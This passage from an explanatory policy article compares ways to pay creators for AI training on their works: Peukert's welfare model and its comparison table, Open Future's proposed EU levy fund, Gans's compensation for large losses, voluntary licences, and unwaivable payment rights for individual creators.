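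A licence for training could leave rights in a person's likeness unchanged, so that companies would still need an actor's consent to sell a replica of them.

### Peukert's model

Christian Peukert, who also led the study of Unsplash's photographers, wrote his analysis for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. He compares policies by their total benefit to users, AI companies and creators, minus the costs of administration and of producing new works.

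The value of AI in his model depends on both existing and new works:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m.

A is the most that the keenest user would pay for AI, and D is the stock of existing works. σ is the share of the stock that developers may use. μ is the number of new works as a fraction of the number needed to keep the stock up to date, up to a maximum of 1. The exponents γ and m determine how much missing works and missing updates matter.

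Peukert sets γ at 2.88, so if owners withdraw 10% of all works, the value of AI falls by 26% (0.9^2.88 ≈ 0.74). For new works, he uses the Unsplash study, in which affected photographers uploaded 21.4% less than expected once image generators were widely available, so μ is 0.786. With m at 0.5, the keenest user would pay √0.786, or about 89%, of the original amount. The total benefit falls by the full 21.4% because each user gets less from the product and fewer people use it, which makes the total depend on the square of A.

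Royalties can prevent this loss by paying for new works. The money available to creators is

pool = (1 − τ) × r × S,

where S is the AI companies' sales, r is the royalty rate and τ is the share that goes to administration. Peukert sets τ at 10%, close to the average overhead of 19 European collecting societies. The list includes GEMA and Stim but hardly any societies for film or visual art.

The royalty pool has to cover the cost of the works that would otherwise be missing. Beyond that point, a higher royalty raises prices, administrative costs and payments to creators without further improving the AI.

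### Four policies compared

The estimated benefit to users is about $97 billion a year, compared with about $7 billion in industry revenue. The estimate comes from experiments that offered Americans real money to give up AI. Peukert stresses that his results are illustrations, not policy advice.

| Policy | What developers may use | Creators' gain after the cost of new works | Total yearly benefit |
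|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | Everything, for a set royalty | $0.003 billion | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | Works whose owners agree | $32.2 billion | $84.6 billion |
| Exception without payment | Everything | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with an opt-out, without payment | Everything except withdrawn works | None | $73.9 billion |

The free exception gives developers all existing works but provides no money for new ones. Adding an opt-out makes this worse, since it leaves developers with fewer works and still raises no money. Current EU law is close to this opt-out system, if its exception for text and data mining covers AI training. In a licensing market, creators earn a great deal, but high prices drive users away, and administration costs $3.8 billion instead of $0.2 billion.

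Under the statutory licence, creators receive about $2.2 billion, which covers the cost of the extra works and leaves them $3 million. Peukert's figures imply that the royalty equals about half of AI sales ($2.4 billion of $4.7 billion), though he calls it modest. By comparison, GEMA is asking for 30% of net income. Under Peukert's formulas, AI companies would roughly double their prices and lose only about 1% of their customers, because most users value AI far more than it costs. The companies would keep almost as much money as before, so users would pay nearly the whole royalty.

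The ranking depends on counting every dollar equally, whoever receives it. Creators would be about $32 billion a year better off in the licensing market, so they have no financial reason to prefer the policy with the highest total benefit. If they had all the bargaining power, their payments would rise to $43 billion and the total would fall to $63.6 billion.

However, individual creators would be unlikely to earn anything close to $32 billion in a real market. Peukert estimates that the deals AI developers had made with content owners by September 2025 were worth at least $300 million. He assumes in his calculation that creators and AI companies have equal bargaining power, but few photographers or session musicians have that much.

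### Paying for future works

Peukert wants the royalty to support new works, not to compensate people for past training. Paying for existing works cannot increase their number. A statutory licence could therefore apply only to future works and leave disputes over older ones to the courts.

Some evidence suggests that creators respond to money. Composers in parts of Italy wrote more and better operas after Napoleon's rule brought copyright there, and artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it. Four studies of image platforms found that creators supplied less after AI arrived, by about 20% in several of the studies. None of the four could show why, so a royalty might not reverse the decline.

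Another assumption of the model is that the money goes to new work. A collecting society that divided it according to members' whole catalogues would pay a songwriter for a hit from 1985 even if she never wrote again. Under Peukert's reasoning, the fund would have to pay only for recent works, or pay more for them. The people whose older books and pictures made today's AI models possible would then get little or nothing. They may reasonably consider this unfair, since a fair payment for past use need not encourage new work.

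### What would change the ranking

The statutory licence's estimated advantage over a free exception depends heavily on m, the degree to which AI relies on new works. News loses its value within days, but a model can learn grammar from an old novel. Peukert did not measure m directly and chose 0.5 as a reasonable middle value. At 0.1, a shortage of new works would do much less damage, and the licence's advantage would shrink from $19 billion to about $2 billion.

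The cost of new works is even less certain. Peukert starts from research that put the fixed cost of a song at $1.14 in 2011, or $1.64 in 2025 dollars. He applies this cost to an abstract stock of about 404 units, a number derived from the survey of AI users and not from a count of works. If 1.5% of the stock needs replacing each month and 21.4% of the new works are missing, the cost is

404 × 0.015 × 0.214 × 1.64 ≈ 2.1,

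which the model treats as billions of dollars. This is close to the $2.2 billion in his results. The calculation also sets one month's replacement against a full year's benefits. If restoring the missing works cost $20 billion a year, a free exception would produce slightly more total benefit than the licence.

The best royalty also depends on how much AI companies compete. Peukert's model sets competition close to its maximum, which keeps prices low before the royalty. If a few companies dominated the market, the same royalty would drive away more users. With weak competition and high administrative costs, the best royalty could be close to zero. The model also has only one price, while many people use chatbots for free. Doubling a price of zero leaves it at zero, so a company might show more advertising or restrict free access instead.

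An authority setting the rate would not know any of these values precisely. Peukert recommends setting it slightly too high, because a rate just above the ideal raises prices a little, while one just below it leaves some new works unfunded and makes the AI less useful to everyone.

### Revenue or profit

A charge on profit would raise nothing from some of the largest AI companies. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. A 10% charge on profit would have raised nothing for creators that quarter, while a 1% charge on revenue would have raised $100 million. Even a profitable company can use accounting to show no profit, as has happened to people who were owed a share of a Hollywood film's net profits.

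A company has to pay a charge on revenue even when it is losing money. A large company with investors may be able to bear this, but a start-up could run out of cash. The law could exempt small companies or charge them a lower rate.

Growth in revenue also changes the rate that a fund needs. Peukert estimated American AI sales from OpenAI's worldwide revenue of $12 billion a year, assuming that 15% of its users were in the United States and that ChatGPT had 80% of the market. At $10 billion a quarter, the same method gives sales of

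$40 billion × 0.15 ÷ 0.8 = $7.5 billion.

If the cost of new works stayed the same and companies again added the royalty to their prices, the royalty would be about a quarter of sales instead of half.

When a model is only one feature of a search engine or office suite, the law would have to either assign part of the product's income to the model or charge an amount per user or request. A charge per request would also cover free products, but, like GEMA's proposed minimum, it could make them too expensive to offer.

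### A European fund

In November 2026, the European think tank Open Future published *Sharing the Value of AI training*, a detailed proposal for a charge on AI companies. Any company that sells access to an AI model in the EU would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into a single fund. The charge would apply if the model had learned from publicly available content, wherever the company was based and wherever it had trained the model.

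In return, owners would lose their right to opt publicly available works out of training. They could still keep works behind a paywall and license them separately, which would suit a newspaper with subscribers better than an illustrator who needs a public portfolio to find clients. Publishers could also keep negotiating over articles that a chatbot fetches to answer questions, because the proposal covers only training.

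Creators and rights owners would receive most of the money through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters, whose collections developers also use. Open Future hasn't set the percentage companies would pay or the size of these shares. It also hasn't settled how to count use when a company doesn't sell access to its model directly.

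Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt until someone sold access to the model. Peukert suggests a similar exemption for research, with a charge on commercial products later developed from it.

Open Future consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Mistral had called for a European content levy earlier in 2026, and it is encouraging that a company that would have to pay supports the idea. But Mistral would also benefit, because a levy in exchange for an end to reservations would give it legal access to far more works than it could license one by one. Its larger American competitors would owe the same percentage on their European sales.

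### Where the proposals stand

On March 10, 2026, the European Parliament passed a resolution on copyright and generative AI. According to Rijo, it calls widespread copyright violations by AI providers a "clear violation of creators' fundamental rights". The resolution doesn't oblige AI companies to pay anyone, because it is not legislation and only the European Commission can propose an EU law. The Commission has since held a consultation on copyright, to which Open Future submitted its proposal in November. It says it wants better pay for creators and easier access to works for AI developers.

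In a December 2025 working paper, an Indian government department proposed a mandatory payment for AI training, linked to the developer's revenue. Collecting societies would distribute the money to registered rights owners, according to Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons*. Bot Populi objects that Wikipedia and other shared sources of knowledge would get nothing, whereas Open Future would reserve a share for them. Requiring registration could also exclude people who have never joined a society, such as many photographers and bloggers.

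An Australian parliamentary committee has also backed paying creators, but in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, Bansal (2026) considers the hardest question still unanswered.

### Paying only for large losses

In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, proposes letting developers train on everything and pay only the creators whom AI has seriously harmed. He assumes that developers cannot negotiate over hundreds of thousands of works in advance, or know then whose sales will suffer. After the model's launch, creators whose losses exceed a threshold could claim lost profits, the difference between what they would have earned if the AI had never existed and what they actually earned.

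Suppose 1,000 people might buy a textbook, and the most they would pay is spread evenly from $80 down to zero. The author earns the most by charging $40 and selling 500 copies, for $20,000. If each reader then has a 25% chance of getting the same content from a chatbot, readers will pay three quarters as much for the book. The best price falls to $30, and the author earns $15,000. With a threshold of $4,000, the author could claim the lost $5,000, but with a threshold of $6,000 they would get nothing.

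In Gans's model, this rule can produce a higher total benefit than either full copyright or none. Authors have nearly as much reason to write as before, and developers can use every work. Developers also have a reason to stop their models from reproducing books, since they pay for the lost sales. Gans limits the plan to models trained on vast collections. *How should we deal with copyright and AI?* favours ordinary copyright for AI products built on a small amount of identifiable content, because the two sides can negotiate.

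Proving the loss is difficult. In *Involuntary Credit*, Brinsa (2026) imagines a novelist who needs an expert to show that AI reduced her sales but can't pay the expert with royalties she never received. If the expert charged the textbook author $7,000, a $5,000 claim would not be worth pursuing. The model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone learns the size of each loss for free. Gans admits that lost profits are hard to measure and that smaller creators may struggle to collect. If readers used several chatbots, the author would also have to show how much of the damage each company had caused.

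A threshold saves administrative costs by leaving small losses unpaid. With a $4,000 threshold, 10,000 illustrators who had each lost $500 would receive nothing, though their losses totalled $5 million. A levy would pay at least some of them without requiring proof of loss, but it would also pay people who had lost nothing.

Gans's plan would remove statutory damages for training copies, although the threat of such damages helped bring about Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Brinsa also warns that a court could end American creators' claims by deciding that training is fair use, without Congress ever passing the law meant to compensate them.

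### The case for voluntary licences

Many rights owners would prefer to keep negotiating licences. *Past, Present and Future of Copyright Licensing*, a collection of essays from a Columbia Law School symposium, includes Matthew Stratton's *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible*. Deals with HarperCollins and News Corp show that AI companies will pay for selected books and for news. A voluntary licence can forbid certain uses, expire after three years or cost more for a valuable archive, while a statutory rate could fix a low price before anyone knew what the works were worth. According to Brinsa, the US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that voluntary licensing may work in some areas, and it preferred to let the market develop before the government stepped in.

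These deals mostly involve large companies. *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (Peukert, 2025) raises the concern that only the largest AI developers will be able to afford important collections, making both AI and publishing more concentrated. A statutory licence would offer the same terms to a start-up as to Google, and would automatically include a photographer without a lawyer. But large publishers could lose money if the statutory rate replaced a better private deal. Open Future's exemption for works behind paywalls would protect some of them.

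In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) defends the EU's current opt-out, which Peukert ranks last. He argues that it lets developers work without a licence for every item while owners keep control. The opt-out pays nothing to authors whose work remains in the training set, and Biga accepts that easier access for developers means less money for owners. He points out that copyright still protects owners when a model's output copies their work, and that an opt-out needs clear, machine-readable rules to be effective.

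### Creators or the companies that hold their rights

A compulsory payment to rights owners may not reach the people who made the works. Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, examined this problem in October 2026. According to Rijo, it seems fair to her for creators to share in the value of AI, but she objects to calling every copyright payment a human right. International human rights law protects authors' interests in works they produced, but a publisher, record label or film studio often owns the copyright.

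If a levy on AI companies paid only copyright owners, American film directors would generally have to bargain with the studios for a share. The Trichordist's *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid* (2026) notes that directors generally don't own the copyright in their films, although their residuals depend on how the studios protect and sell those films. Nolan, who heads the directors' union, wants to hold studios to account for protecting the copyrights.

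Peukert mentions that publishers and other intermediaries take a large part of copyright income, but his model treats creators as a single group. If only half of the pool reached the people who decide whether to make new work, the royalty in his example would have to rise from about half of AI sales to more than two thirds. This may overstate the problem, since some publishers use their share to pay advances for new books.

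One remedy is an unwaivable right to payment, like those Spain and Belgium already give some creators. A collecting society would claim the creators' share from the AI company and pay them directly, so a producer couldn't demand that share as a condition of the job. Christophe Geiger's *Elaborating a Human Rights Friendly Copyright Framework For Generative AI* (2024) proposes a right to payment for human creators whenever companies use their works for commercial AI training. This payment would replace the EU's opt-out, according to Infojustice. Similar schemes in Europe sometimes split the money equally between authors and producers. Lucchi's 2025 legal study for the European Parliament also recommended an unwaivable payment, Peukert notes, and both Lucchi and Peukert consider it unrealistic to track every work.

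Suppose a film's share of the fund is €100 a year and the law reserves half for its writers, director and actors. Without that rule, a producer with a full buyout would keep the full €100. For an old film, the creators gain €50 a year, because the producer cannot reduce their fees retroactively. For a new film, the producer may offer lower fees to make up for the €50, which is also a risk with France's ban on buyouts for screen composers. An unwaivable share therefore helps creators of old works most, but Peukert wants the money to encourage new ones.

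The share may also be too small to matter. If 20 people divided the €50 equally, each would receive €2.50 a year, and a society could spend much of that on finding the right actor. It could save money by paying only once a balance reached a minimum, but people with few credits might wait years. Some schemes avoid tiny payments by funding grants, pensions or new productions instead. Izyumenko finds a weakness in both a general charge for culture and a personal payment. A grant can support someone's next film, but the recipient may not be the person whose work the developers used.

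Lawmakers might also need to change the right for it to survive a legal challenge. If the EU's judges adopt Advocate General Szpunar's view that creators must remain free to allow a use without charge, and apply it to AI, lawmakers would have to let a photographer offer her pictures for free while still preventing a studio from making an actor give up payment.
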